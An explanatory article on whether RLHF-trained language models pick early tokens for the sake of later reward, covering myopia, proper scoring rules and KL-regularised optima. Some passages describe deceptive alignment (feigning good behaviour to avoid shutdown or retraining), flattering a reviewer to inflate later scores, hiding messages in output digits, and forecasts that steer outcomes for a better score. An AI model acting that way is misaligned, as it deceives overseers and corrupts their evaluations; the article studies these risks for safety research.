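# Whether RLHF-trained language models choose tokens with an eye to how later tokens will be scored

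## What it means for a model to look ahead

A language model is a program that computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is. It writes one token at a time, and a token may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Developers train the models behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token of existing text. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model produces its own answers, and training raises the scores those answers receive from a second model, which is used in place of human judges.

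Pretraining scores every token separately, while RLHF gives one score to a whole answer. In RLHF, choosing a token that looks unlikely on its own can therefore improve the score if well-scored text tends to follow it. Since at least 2022, alignment researchers (who study how to make AI systems pursue what people intend) have argued over whether RLHF-trained models choose tokens for this reason. Much of the argument has been about what "looking ahead" means.

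### From probabilities to text

Given the words "The capital of France is", a model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which typically contains tens of thousands of tokens. "Paris" might get 0.9, "a" 0.02, and "seventeen" almost nothing. A routine outside the model then samples a token, which means drawing one at random according to these probabilities. It adds the token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating until it draws a special end marker. In ordinary use, tokens stay fixed once drawn.

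The probability of a whole text x₁, x₂, …, xₙ is then a product of steps, where the bar means "given":

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

A language model predicts each token from all the earlier ones, so its predictions are not statistically independent, though people sometimes describe them that way. Predicting one token at a time does not limit foresight either, because any probability distribution over texts can be factored into such predictions. This includes a distribution that gives all its probability to flawless sonnets, whose first lines already suit their last. The predictions can sensibly be called independent only if each token's probability would stay the same however a judge scored the tokens after it. The dispute is over whether the predictions of RLHF-trained models are independent in this sense.

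### What pretraining and RLHF score

During pretraining, the model receives existing text and, at each position, outputs probabilities for the next token. The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually comes next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the average loss. A poor prediction at one position doesn't change the text the model receives at the next, because the model's predictions are never added to that text.

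A model with only this training is a base model, and it continues text more readily than it answers questions. In an example from the RLHF Book, an online textbook, the base model Llama 3.1 405B continues the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush's name, then goes on to the governor of Florida, some dated news items and calendar facts about 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which went through RLHF and other further training, names Bush in one sentence, gives his terms of office in another, and stops.

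The standard recipe for RLHF has three steps. Developers first train the base model on examples of questions with good answers, still using the token-by-token loss. They then collect human comparisons between answers and use them to train a reward model, usually another copy of a language model, which rates a piece of text with a single number, usually called a sequence-level reward. In the last step, the language model samples answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the language model's parameters to make the tokens of high-scoring answers more probable. The RLHF Book calls training on example answers a "per-token update" and says that RLHF works at the level of the response. An answer of two hundred tokens may receive a reward of 1.7, but that number doesn't show which tokens were responsible for it.

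Reward models are imperfect stand-ins for human judgement, and a language model trained against one for too long tends to produce text that scores well but reads badly. Developers therefore train the model to maximize its score minus a penalty, which grows as the model's probabilities move away from those of the reference model, a copy saved before reinforcement learning. This is called the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

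The two stages also differ in where the text comes from. In RLHF the model generates the text itself, so its early tokens become the context for its later ones, and one score covers them all. If a harmless opening word usually leads to a badly scored paragraph, that word usually receives the bad score too.

### Anticipation, pre-caching and non-myopic choice

The choice between "a" and "an" depends on the sound that follows, so an English speaker who says "an" has already narrowed down the next word. A model that took no account of what was coming could do little better than guess from how common each article is.

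In an online discussion that followed a 2022 experiment on whether models avoid offensive answers, one participant tried this on GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020. The first prompt described a zoo exhibit with a fierce orange predator from India and stopped just before the article. GPT-3 gave a higher probability to "a", which fits "tiger", than to "an". When the participant forced "an", GPT-3 continued with "Indian tiger", which made the phrase grammatical, but the probability it gave to "an" was still low.

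The second prompt described a clever orange great ape from Indonesia. The commenter reasoned that GPT-3 should give "a" and "an" in a ratio of about 95:5 if it followed general frequency, and about 5:95 if its output reflected a forecast of "orangutan". The actual ratio was about 55:45. GPT-3 continued with "orangutan" after either article.

The commenter attributed the result to inconsistency among writers, saying that "a orangutan" appears even on pages from National Geographic, the WWF and Wikipedia. Training text would contain many such pages, so a near-even split could be an accurate prediction of inconsistent usage. This explanation is plausible, but the commenter thought of it after seeing the result and gave no count of the two phrases.

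Log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities, make the result easier to read. A split of 95:5 is odds of 19 to 1 for "a", with a natural logarithm of 2.9. A split of 55:45 is odds of 1.2 to 1, with a logarithm of 0.2. If GPT-3 started at 95:5, which is a guess, the description of the ape moved it a long way towards "an", though not far enough to prefer it.

The two prompts also differ by several words. The commenter conceded that a phrase such as "clever great ape" might favour "an" through word association alone, without the model forecasting the noun. The commenter also suspected "colored orange", but that phrase appears in both prompts, so it can't explain a difference between them. A better test, which the commenter proposed but did not run, would keep the prompt fixed except for one artificial token at the start that indicates whether the final noun begins with a vowel.

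If the forecast is real, it is a case of anticipation, in which a model uses a forecast of later tokens to predict the next token better. The commenter took it as proof that GPT-3 was not myopic, since a myopic model would compute nothing beyond the next token. The two researchers whose experiment had started the discussion disagreed. They defined a model as myopic if everything it computes, including any forecast of later tokens, serves only to lower the loss on the next token. Inferring "orangutan" fits that definition because it lowers the loss on "an". A non-myopic model would accept a higher loss on the article to do better on the noun, and there is no sign of that in the zoo prompts.

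The researchers' definition is more useful for studying RLHF because it requires more than anticipation. Every competent base model must anticipate to some degree, or it would often start sentences it could not finish grammatically, so finding anticipation alone in an RLHF-trained model would not show what RLHF adds.

A model can also pre-cache, which means computing something at one position only because it will help predictions at later positions. Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that compute a set of internal numbers at each position, which later positions can use through a mechanism called attention. When a model processes the words "The Eiffel Tower", it may retrieve the tower's location immediately, even though the next token is probably "is" and the location does not help predict it. Retrieving the location need not change the probability of "is".

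In a non-myopic choice, a token's probability changes because of how the text after it will score. Suppose a zoo prompt leaves a tiger and an orangutan equally likely, and the reward model happens to give higher scores to answers about tigers. Neither "a" nor "an" is better in itself. If RLHF raises the probability of "a" from 0.5 to 0.8 because "tiger" leads to a higher score, the choice is non-myopic. The definition depends on the cause of the change as well as its size. A prompt that mentioned stripes would also raise the probability of "a", but only because it makes "tiger" more likely to follow, regardless of the score.

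### Three kinds of myopia

Researchers have discussed myopia as a property of AI systems since at least August 2019, the date of the earliest entries on *Myopia*, a page that collects posts on the subject from the forum LessWrong. The word had several meanings by the time janus (2023) set out to separate them in *How LLMs are and are not myopic*.

Cognitive myopia means that a model does not consider the future at all. Pretraining does not reward cognitive myopia. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* illustrates this with chess, where working out how the opponent will reply several moves on helps a model predict a player's next move.

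Value myopia means placing no value on anything past the present step. For a predictor, only the accuracy of the next prediction would count. The post argues that pretraining does not produce this either, even though the loss is computed token by token. Training adjusts each parameter according to how a small change in it would alter the loss. Because later positions attend to earlier ones, this includes the effect of earlier computation on later losses. Training therefore shapes earlier computation to help with later predictions, which is called pre-caching. Since a model has limited capacity at each position, it may lose a little accuracy on the present token to gain more on a later one.

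Accuracy is lost in that trade because two computations compete for limited capacity. The model does not favour tokens that lead to good continuations, so the trade is not non-myopic choice, though readers could easily mistake it for that.

Consequence-blindness, the property most directly relevant to RLHF, means that a model does not account for how its output affects what comes later. Pretraining on human text is consequence-blind in theory, because the text is already written and the model's predictions can't change it. Training therefore doesn't reward a model for predicting tokens that would make the rest of the text easier to predict. According to janus, failing to distinguish accurate prediction from steering towards predictable text is one of the most common sources of confusion on the subject.

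In a comment under the post, Caspar Oesterheld built a small model that separates value myopia from consequence-blindness. The data come in triplets (x, z₁, z₂), and the task is to predict z₁ from x, then z₂ from x and z₁. One component, f, turns x into a summary y. A second, g₁, predicts z₁ from y, and a third, g₂, predicts z₂ from y and the true z₁. Training adjusts f and g₁ to lower the loss on z₁, and f and g₂ to lower the loss on z₂.

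Because both predictions use f, it is not value-myopic. If f is small, training will sacrifice some accuracy on z₁ where doing so improves accuracy on z₂ enough. Now suppose that z₂ is always 0 when z₁ is 0, but depends on x in some complicated way when z₁ is 1. The arrangement as a whole is consequence-blind because g₂ receives the true z₁ whatever g₁ predicted, so predicting z₁ = 0 more often would not make the second prediction easier.

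Oesterheld added that the result for f depends on g₂ receiving the true value. If g₂ received the output of g₁ instead, training would push f to shape that output for the sake of z₂. RLHF resembles this altered version because the model continues from its own tokens, but it differs in scoring the answer by its reward rather than by how easy it was to predict. The 2023 post discusses the end of consequence-blindness mainly for models that train on AI-generated text, and it mentions reinforcement learning only in passing, as a stronger competitor to pure imitation. Still, pretraining is consequence-blind because the model's outputs cannot change the training text, and that condition fails when the model writes the text and then receives a score for it.

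All three terms primarily describe what a training procedure rewards. The post warns that a myopic training goal does not guarantee a myopic model, because a trained network may perform computations that the goal did not require. Conversely, a procedure that rewards non-myopic choice may produce little of it.

### One answer or many

A model could look ahead within the answer it is writing, or it could write one answer in a way that improves the scores of other answers. In the first case, the model might avoid a subject in its opening sentence because it would handle that subject badly in the rest of the answer. The second case would be much stranger: a model might, for example, flatter a human reviewer in one answer so that the reviewer rates later, unrelated answers more generously.

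Researchers use the word "episode" to mark the boundary. Two pieces of generated text belong to the same episode if the model produced one of them with the other in its input. A long conversation is a single episode because the model generates each reply with the earlier replies in its input. In the case of the flattered reviewer, the influence crosses from one episode to another because it passes through a person rather than the prompt. The usual RLHF update credits an answer only with its own score, so it creates no direct incentive for this kind of influence.

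One participant in the 2022 discussion wanted to reserve the word "non-myopic" for looking ahead across episodes. The researchers replied that myopia at each step is a separate property, and probably an easier one to verify. Checking for it requires detecting whether the model optimises over several steps, whereas ruling out planning across episodes would require showing that any such optimisation stops at the end of the episode. How later tokens affect the choice of earlier ones is a question about a single answer, and evidence that a model looks ahead within one answer is not evidence that it looks ahead across answers.

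### Why safety researchers ask

Researchers are interested in myopia largely because they worry about deceptive alignment, in which a system whose aims differ from its developers' behaves well for a time to deceive them or the training process. It would presumably do this to avoid shutdown or retraining, and to gain the power that people would give to a system they trust. Such a plan gives up something now for a later return, so a system that puts no weight on later returns has little motive to follow it. Because this deception could be very hard to detect directly, researchers proposed testing for non-myopia as a likely precursor.

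Short-sightedness can also be a deliberate design choice. *MONA* (2025), a training method from Google DeepMind, combines short-sighted optimisation with far-sighted reward to keep agents from learning multi-step plans that earn high reward through unwanted behaviour.

Whether models look ahead would matter to developers even if deceptive alignment never occurred. If training penalizes wrong statements more heavily than evasive ones, a model that accounts for the whole answer's score may learn to be vague from its first words whenever a question is hard.

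Myopia does not guarantee safety. As janus pointed out, a model that ignores the consequences of its outputs will still produce power-seeking text if it imitates power-seeking people, although the aims in that text belong to the imitated character.

Others doubt that the choice of tokens within an answer has much to do with deception. One commenter in the 2022 discussion agreed that the main risk factors for deceptive alignment are worth tracking, but would not have guessed that this type of myopia was among the top five. Another brought up beam search, a long-established method in which software outside the model keeps several partial sentences and picks the one with the highest total probability. Beam search removes most short-sightedness within a sentence, and the commenter found it hard to believe that switching it on would make a system meaningfully more or less safe. The comparison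 is inexact because RLHF changes the model's parameters and beam search does not. But it does show that preferring one article over another as the next token is very different from planning to outlast training.

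## What next-token training rewards

Pretraining a model to minimise prediction errors does not lead it to favour unlikely tokens just because they make the rest of the text easy to predict. A commenter under *How LLMs are and are not myopic* reported often meeting the idea that it does, and rightly disagreed. This result depends on conditions that RLHF removes.

### Scoring rules that reward honesty

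Write p for the model's probabilities. The pretraining loss on a text is the sum of the losses at its tokens:

L = −log p(x₁) − log p(x₂ | x₁) − … − log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

By the chain rule, the probability of a text is the product of these step-by-step probabilities. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so L, the sum of the token losses, also equals −log p(x₁, …, xₙ), the loss on the text as a whole.

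The log loss used to train language models is the negative of the logarithmic score, log pᵢ, which is a strictly proper scoring rule, as Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) note in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. A scoring rule S(p, i) scores a forecaster who announces probabilities p when outcome i occurs, and S(p, q) is the average score when outcomes follow probabilities q. In *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024) call a rule proper if S(p, q) ≤ S(q, q) for every p, which means that no forecast scores better on average than the true probabilities. The rule is strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when p = q.

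Suppose a certain word follows a phrase 70% of the time. A model that gives the word a probability of 0.7 has an average loss of 0.61. A model that gives it 0.9 has a lower loss when the word appears but a much higher loss when it doesn't, so its average loss is 0.76. Many natural-looking scoring rules don't favor the true probability in this way. If the reward were the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, the model would average 0.58 by giving the word 0.7 and 0.70 by giving it 1.

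The true probabilities are optimal under other strictly proper scoring rules too, not just the logarithmic one. Shao and colleagues also trained language models with two of these other rules, applied token by token.

### Looking ahead makes no difference at the optimum

One commenter on the 2022 experiment used this property to argue against the researchers' definition of non-myopia, which involves accepting a higher loss on one token for a lower loss on later ones. The best forecast of the next token gives each possible token its probability under the distribution that the training text follows, given the text so far. The best forecast of the next twenty tokens does the same for each possible run of twenty. Adding up the probabilities of all the runs that begin with "an" gives the next-token probability of "an", so an ideal short-range forecaster and an ideal long-range forecaster give "an"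 the same probability.

The converse also holds. Shao and colleagues show that if a model matches q at every step, the product of its step probabilities matches q for whole texts.

Splitting up the expected loss shows why a trade between tokens cannot pay:

Expected loss = H(q) + Σₜ E[KL(q(· | x₁…xₜ₋₁) ‖ p(· | x₁…xₜ₋₁))]

H(q) is the entropy of the text, the unpredictability that no model can remove. The sum adds up the divergence between the true next-token probabilities and the model's at each position t. E is the average over earlier tokens drawn from the training text. Every divergence is zero or positive. If a model already matches q and then raises one token's probability, the divergence at that position grows. The others stay the same, because the earlier tokens they depend on come from q, not from the model.

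The equivalence holds for probabilities but not for picking the single most probable continuation. Suppose "a" comes next with probability 0.6 and is followed by one of ten equally likely tokens, while "b" has probability 0.4 and is always followed by "c". The most probable next token is "a", but the most probable pair is "b c", with probability 0.4, while each pair starting with "a" has probability 0.06. A search routine that looks two tokens ahead would choose "b", even though the model's best forecast for the next token is still 0.6 for "a".

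### The rare string and the run of "a"

*Steering Behaviour* (Murphy and Kinniment, 2022), the post that reports the experiment, proposes a case in which steering towards predictable text would be easy to see. A training set contains 9,999 uses of "this" in varied English sentences, and one use in which "this" is followed by the string "~!@" and then a very long run of the letter "a". After the first few letters, a model can predict the rest of the run with almost no loss. A model that steered towards predictable text would therefore give "~!@" a probability much higher than 1 in 10,000 after "this", which is its frequency in the data.

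The string follows "this" once in 10,000 times, or 0.01% of the time. The post's figure of 0.1% is a slip that does not affect the reasoning. If a model gives the string probability r and keeps the other words in their correct proportions, the part of the total loss that depends on r is −log r − 9,999 × log(1 − r).

| Probability given to "~!@" | Loss on the one rare use | Added loss on the 9,999 ordinary uses | Total |
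|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 9.2 | 1.0 | 10.2 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 10.0 | 16.9 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 100.5 | 105.1 |

The total is lowest when the model gives "~!@" a probability equal to its true frequency. Raising the probability to 1% makes the total ten times as large, and no saving elsewhere offsets the increase, because the training text stays the same. In the one document with the run of "a", "~!@" is already in the context when the model predicts the letters, so they are just as easy to predict whatever probability it gave "~!@". In the other 9,999 cases, the sentence continues as its writer wrote it.

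Machine-learning researchers call this arrangement teacher forcing. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) contrasts it with inference, where the model predicts each token from the tokens it has itself produced. Suppose a developer changed the training procedure so that, after "this", the model continued from its own choice and was penalized for how unpredictable the next hundred tokens were. If ordinary English added 3 per token to the loss and the run of "a" added nothing, raising the string's probability from 0.01% to 1% would remove about 3 from the loss per use of "this" and add less than 0.01. Training would then push the model hard towards the string.

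Murphy and Kinniment suggested running the test on real models, though they expected it to be difficult to search enormous training sets for suitable strings. They would count the appearance of "~!@" as a failure, but even a perfect predictor would produce it about once in 10,000 samples, so it would be better to read its probability directly. A raised probability could still mean only that the model had learned a rare event badly, so the test would also need equally rare strings followed by unpredictable text.

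### What limited capacity changes

The discussion so far has assumed that each probability can change independently. A real network computes all of them from one set of parameters, so improving one prediction can make another worse. Caspar Oesterheld's toy model shows what kind of trade-off this allows. In it, a shared component f summarises the input for two predictors, g₁ and g₂.

For example, suppose the input records two fair coin tosses, and f can carry the result of only one. The first target, z₁, matches the first toss 75% of the time, and the second target, z₂, always matches the second toss. If f carries the first toss, the loss is 0.562 on z₁ and 0.693 on z₂, a total of 1.255. If it carries the second, the loss is 0.693 on z₁ and zero on z₂. Training will favour carrying the second toss, which gives up some accuracy on z₁ for a larger gain on z₂.

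Without the first toss, g₁ gives each value of z₁ a probability of 50%. This forecast is less informative, but it does not favor either value.

If f could pass on both tosses, the losses would be 0.562 and zero, with no tradeoff between them. David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, asked in a comment on *How LLMs are and are not myopic* whether a model with infinite capacity would still sacrifice accuracy on the next token. Oesterheld answered that it would not, because the effect comes entirely from capacity constraints. Actual transformers always have such constraints, and how much they pre-cache has to be measured.

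Oesterheld gave another example, about whether a model would hide messages to itself in its output. Let z₁ be the x-th Fibonacci number and z₂ the next one, and suppose g₁ can compute Fibonacci numbers but g₂ is too small to. For x = 10, the correct z₁ is 55. If g₁ wrote 55.0000000000034, g₂ could get z₂ by adding 55 to the previous number, 34, which is in the trailing digits. Training does not produce this trick, because g₂ receives the true z₁, which has no extra digits, and the loss on z₂ is not used to adjust g₁. If g₁ did add the digits, training would soon remove them, because they make g₁'s own prediction less accurate.

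Similarly, a model working on a long problem in ordinary text might keep the question within its limited context by restating it now and then. In a dialogue on LessWrong between habryka and dxu, habryka argued that a system trained to imitate people would do this only as often as people do, although the habit would reduce its prediction accuracy only slightly. It wouldn't surprise habryka if a few hundred to a thousand examples of reinforcement learning were enough to teach the habit. The dialogue reports no experiment testing this guess.

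### When the forecast can change the text

Proper scoring rules reward honesty on the assumption that a forecast does not affect the outcome it predicts. In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) find this assumption stated explicitly as early as 1956 and prove that, without it, the classical rules generally fail to elicit correct forecasts.

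Oesterheld and colleagues illustrate such influence with a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers decide whether to withdraw their money partly based on the forecast. Under the example's formula, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are each accurate once readers have reacted. The expected log loss is 0.33 for the forecasts of 10% and 90%, and 0.67 for 60%, so among accurate forecasts the AI scores better when the outcome is more predictable. It gets its best score, an expected loss of 0.25, by forecasting 97%. That forecast helps cause the run and overstates its likelihood, which is then about 94%.

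Pretraining on text that people wrote before the model existed satisfies the 1956 assumption. But a growing share of training text comes from language models, and *How LLMs are and are not myopic* treats such text as a partial exception with unclear effects. One reader objected that a model predicting another model's output is not predicting itself. The objection is a strong one, because web pages written by an older model already exist when a developer trains a new model on them, and changing the new model's parameters will not alter those pages.

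Influence can still build up over successive models, as the output of one becomes training text for the next. Oesterheld and colleagues analysed repeated retraining in which each round treats the current data as fixed. They found that it leads to accurate or nearly accurate forecasts rather than the exaggerated ones that would maximise the score. Their setting is much simpler than a language model's, but the result suggests that text can depend on a model's past outputs without training rewarding the model for steering.

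Training rewards steering when it credits a model for the effects of its own output. Another commenter under the 2023 post gave the example of o1, an OpenAI model trained by reinforcement learning on its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Each token in that reasoning becomes input to later computation, so the commenter concluded that o1's next-token predictions were definitely not consequence-blind.

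A change in the learning algorithm can have a similar effect. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied systems that can change their own future inputs, as a recommender does when its content drives some users away. Adding meta-learning, an outer process that adjusts how the system learns, revealed incentives to cause such changes. In a toy recommendation environment, strong meta-learners performed better by shifting their own inputs.

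### A myopic objective may not give a myopic model

The proper-scoring argument identifies the probabilities with the lowest expected loss on the training text. Many different computations could produce those probabilities, and these computations could behave differently on text unlike anything in training. Oesterheld attached this caveat to his toy model, writing that the learning process might in principle favour a model that understands its situation and is extremely non-myopic. According to the 2023 post, a match between goal and model is more likely for predictive training than for other kinds.

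A mismatch could appear when a model continues its own output, which tends to drift from the kind of text it was trained on. According to the post, larger models often recognise that they are generating text. Readers asked for a reproducible demonstration in base models. The replies described personal experience, referred to outputs that one participant could not share, and mentioned work in progress.

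*Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test* (2023) proposed adapting the tests from the 2020 paper to language models. One participant in the discussion doubted that anyone could yet tell a model's own behaviour from that of a character it was simulating, because a model that steers a conversation may only be predicting what a manipulative speaker would say. Another suggested testing on material, perhaps in an invented language, so far from the training text that simple imitation could not explain the result.

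## How a score for the whole answer changes early tokens

Unlike pretraining, RLHF rewards a model for choosing tokens that lead to a higher-scoring answer, because each token it samples affects what it is likely to write next, and therefore the score.

### Credit for what follows

Once the reward model has given a sampled answer a score R, the simplest reinforcement learning algorithm, the policy gradient, moves the language model's parameters in this direction:

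(R − c) × Σₜ ∇ log π(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt, yₜ is the token at position t, and π is the probability the model gives it. The symbol ∇ marks the gradient, the change in the parameters that raises the token's log-probability fastest. The baseline c is a typical score for the prompt. The update pushes up the probability of every token in the answer if the answer scores above the baseline, and pushes those probabilities down if it scores below.

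Training aims to raise the average score, Σ π(y) R(y), summed over all possible answers y, and the formula follows from taking the gradient of this sum. The gradient of π(y) equals π(y) times the gradient of log π(y), so the gradient of the average score is the average of R(y) ∇ log π(y) over the model's own samples. The log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, so the gradient splits into one term per token, each multiplied by the score for the whole answer. Subtracting c from the score makes the updates less noisy without changing their average direction.

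Suppose a model opens its answer with token A (probability 0.7) or token B (probability 0.3) and then writes an ending. The reward model scores only the ending, giving 1 to a good one and 0 to any other. A good ending follows A with probability 0.2 and B with probability 0.9, so the average score is 0.41. With that average as the baseline, answers that open with B score 0.49 above it on average, and answers that open with A score 0.21 below it. Training therefore tends to raise the probability of B and lower that of A from the first update.

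Single samples are much less reliable. Only one in five answers that open with A ends well, but that answer still raises the probability of A. A token with no influence on the rest of the answer also gets the same multiplier as the token that determined how the answer turned out. Over many samples, the changes to the uninfluential token's probability cancel out, because good and bad scores follow it as often as they follow its alternatives.

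### Value functions and discounting

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's predecessor InstructGPT, reduces this noise with a value function. This second learned component estimates, from the text so far, how much reward is still to come. According to *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024), PPO in practice applies the reward model's score only at the last token and gives every token its own share of the KL penalty.

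Leaving the penalty aside for a moment, an accurate value function would estimate 0.41 before the opening, 0.2 after A and 0.9 after B. PPO can credit each token with the change in this estimate:

- B receives +0.49, and a good ending after it receives +0.10.
- A receives −0.21, and a good ending after it receives +0.80.

Both pairs add up to 0.59, the score of 1 minus the baseline, but A no longer gets credit when an answer scores well only because of its ending. The value function is a learned forecast, however, and where it is wrong, early tokens get the wrong credit. Implementations usually blend its estimates with the actual score.

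PPO also has a discount factor, γ, which multiplies a reward by γ for every token of delay. With γ = 0.99, a score that arrives 200 tokens later counts for 13% of its full value, and with γ = 0.95 it counts for less than 0.01%. With γ = 0, the opening token would get no credit for the ending, and the KL penalty would hold A and B at 0.7 and 0.3. According to Rafailov and colleagues, RLHF typically doesn't use a discount below 1, so the first token of a long answer gets as much credit for the final score as the last.

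### One action or many

In the token-level formulation of RLHF, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is the text with that token added. This idea predates today's chat assistants. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models* (2019) describes next-token models as policies whose actions are symbols and whose states are the beginnings of sequences.

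The alternative is to treat the whole answer as one action. The model receives a prompt, picks one of the possible answers, and gets a score. Researchers call this setup a contextual bandit. It has no later steps, so there are no future rewards to discount and, formally, nothing to look ahead to.

A model trained this way can still learn to choose early tokens that lead to a high-scoring answer. It produces its single action token by token, and the action's log-probability is a sum over tokens, so the policy gradient is exactly the one above. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a newer algorithm, has no value function and compares each answer's score with those of other answers to the same prompt. In its usual form it applies one multiplier to the whole answer, and early tokens still get credit for what follows them.

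The KL penalty is also the same whether the whole answer or each token is treated as an action. *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) shows that the divergence between two distributions over whole answers equals the expected sum of the divergences at each token. With no discount and a model flexible enough to represent any distribution, the two formulations therefore have the same optimum. They differ in how noisy the updates are and in what happens when the value function is wrong. Rafailov and colleagues nonetheless call standard practice an "interesting contradiction", because developers learn the reward as if the whole answer were a single action, as in a bandit problem, and then optimise it token by token.

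Discussions of discounting can be confusing because a "step" may mean either a token or a whole reply. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) point out that developers of chat models such as ChatGPT treat each reply as a separate bandit problem, which amounts to a discount factor of 0 between replies. The first token of a reply can still get full credit for that reply's last sentence, even if the model gets no credit for how the user's next turn goes.

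### The optimum under a KL penalty

Write ref(y) for the probability the reference model gives to an answer y, and b for the weight of the KL penalty. RLHF then tries to maximise the average, over the model's own answers, of

R(y) − b × log(π(y) / ref(y))

If π could be any distribution over answers, the best choice would be

π*(y) = ref(y) × exp(R(y)/b) / Z

where Z is the sum of ref(y) × exp(R(y)/b) over all answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the best choice, take logarithms and rearrange to get R(y) = b log(π*(y)/ref(y)) + b log Z. With this in place of R(y), the objective becomes

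b log Z − b × KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so no other distribution does as well.

The probability of an opening token is the total probability of all the answers that begin with it. Adding these up gives

π*(a) = ref(a) × W(a) / Z

where W(a) is the average of exp(R/b) over the reference model's continuations of a. The same formula holds at later positions, with the text so far added to the context and the probabilities normalised over the candidates for the next token. When comparing two tokens, the normalising constant cancels:

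log(π*(B)/π*(A)) = log(ref(B)/ref(A)) + log(W(B)/W(A))

The last term is the shift in log-odds that training would produce at the optimum. Later text affects the choice only through W. If continuations of A and B have the same W, the shift is zero, however high or low they score. Adding a constant to every score also has no effect, because it multiplies both averages by the same factor. Researchers can compare a measured shift with this prediction, but the formula does not show whether the trained model does more than predict a different set of texts.

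### The two openings at the optimum

In the example with A and B, let b = 0.5. Then exp(R/b) is 7.389 for a good ending and 1 for a bad one.

| Answer | Reference probability | exp(R/b) | Product | Optimal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, good ending | 0.14 | 7.389 | 1.034 | 0.286 |
| A, bad ending | 0.56 | 1 | 0.560 | 0.155 |
| B, good ending | 0.27 | 7.389 | 1.995 | 0.551 |
| B, bad ending | 0.03 | 1 | 0.030 | 0.008 |

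The products add up to Z, about 3.62, and dividing each one by Z gives the last column. The two answers that open with B have a combined probability of about 0.56, up from 0.3.

The token formula gives the same result. W(A) is 0.2 × 7.389 + 0.8 = 2.278, and W(B) is 0.9 × 7.389 + 0.1 = 6.750. The log-odds of B against A rise by log(6.750/2.278) = 1.09, from −0.85 to 0.24. B becomes the more likely opening, even though the reward model never scored either token on its own.

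Training also changes the endings. At the optimum, a good ending follows A with probability 0.65 instead of 0.2, and B with probability 0.985 instead of 0.9. Because A's endings improve more, avoiding A raises the score less than it would with the original endings. If a developer froze the endings and trained only the opening, the shift would be the difference in average score divided by b, or 0.7/0.5 = 1.4, and the probability of B would reach 0.63. Similarly, a model that learns to handle a subject better gains less by avoiding it.

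### Large and small penalties

Changing b changes how far the optimum moves from the reference model:

| b | W(A) | W(B) | Probability of B | Log-odds shift | Chance of a good ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.021 | 1.095 | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 1.344 | 2.546 | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 2.278 | 6.750 | 0.56 | 1.09 | 0.84 |
| 0.1 | 4,406 | 19,824 | 0.66 | 1.50 | over 0.99 |

When b is large, exp(R/b) is close to 1 + R/b, so the shift is close to the difference in average score divided by b. At b = 10 that is 0.07, which would be hard to distinguish from noise in a real model. Only the ratio of the score to b matters, so a value of b means little without the scale of the reward model's scores.

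Even when b is small, the model doesn't always choose B, because both openings can lead to the top score of 1. The optimum approaches the reference model's distribution restricted to answers that end well, and B opens about 66% (0.27/0.41) of those.

The result changes greatly if the top scores differ even slightly. Suppose a good ending scores 1.1 after A and 1 after B. The average score is then 0.22 for A and 0.9 for B. At b = 0.5, B is still more likely, with a probability of 0.53. At b = 0.02, the probability of B falls to about 0.01. A heavy penalty favours the opening with the better average continuation, while a very light one favours the opening that can lead to the best-scoring ending, even if the reference model seldom writes that ending.

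Actual training may not reach the result the formula gives. The formula includes every possible continuation, but the policy gradient can credit a token only with endings the model has sampled. An ending with an extremely high score that appears once in a billion answers could dominate W without appearing in a training run.

### From answer scores to token scores

The formula for W averages over every continuation. Blondel and colleagues reach the same optimum one token at a time, by comparing two kinds of model. An energy-based model assigns a number to each complete text, then exponentiates these numbers and divides by the sum of the results to get probabilities. The optimum π* has this form, with R(y)/b + log ref(y) as the number for each answer y. An autoregressive model, the usual kind of language model, assigns a number to each possible next token. It is often thought to lack foresight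 because it works only from the text so far.

Blondel and colleagues prove that the two kinds match exactly if each can use any table of numbers. Let r(s, y) be the part of the total score assigned to token y after text s. If the score doesn't divide naturally among tokens, all of it can go to the last one. The matching next-token score is

q(s, y) = r(s, y) + V(s + y)

where s + y is the text with the new token added, and V is the logarithm of the sum of exp(q) over the tokens that could come next. For the token that ends the answer, q is simply r. The calculation starts at the ends of all possible answers and works backwards.

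Later tokens affect the next-token score through the term V. With a reference model, V becomes the logarithm of an average of exp(q) under that model. In the A/B example, V is log 2.278 = 0.82 after A and log 6.750 = 1.91 after B. Multiplying 0.7 by exp(0.82) and 0.3 by exp(1.91), then normalising, again gives 0.44 for A and 0.56 for B.

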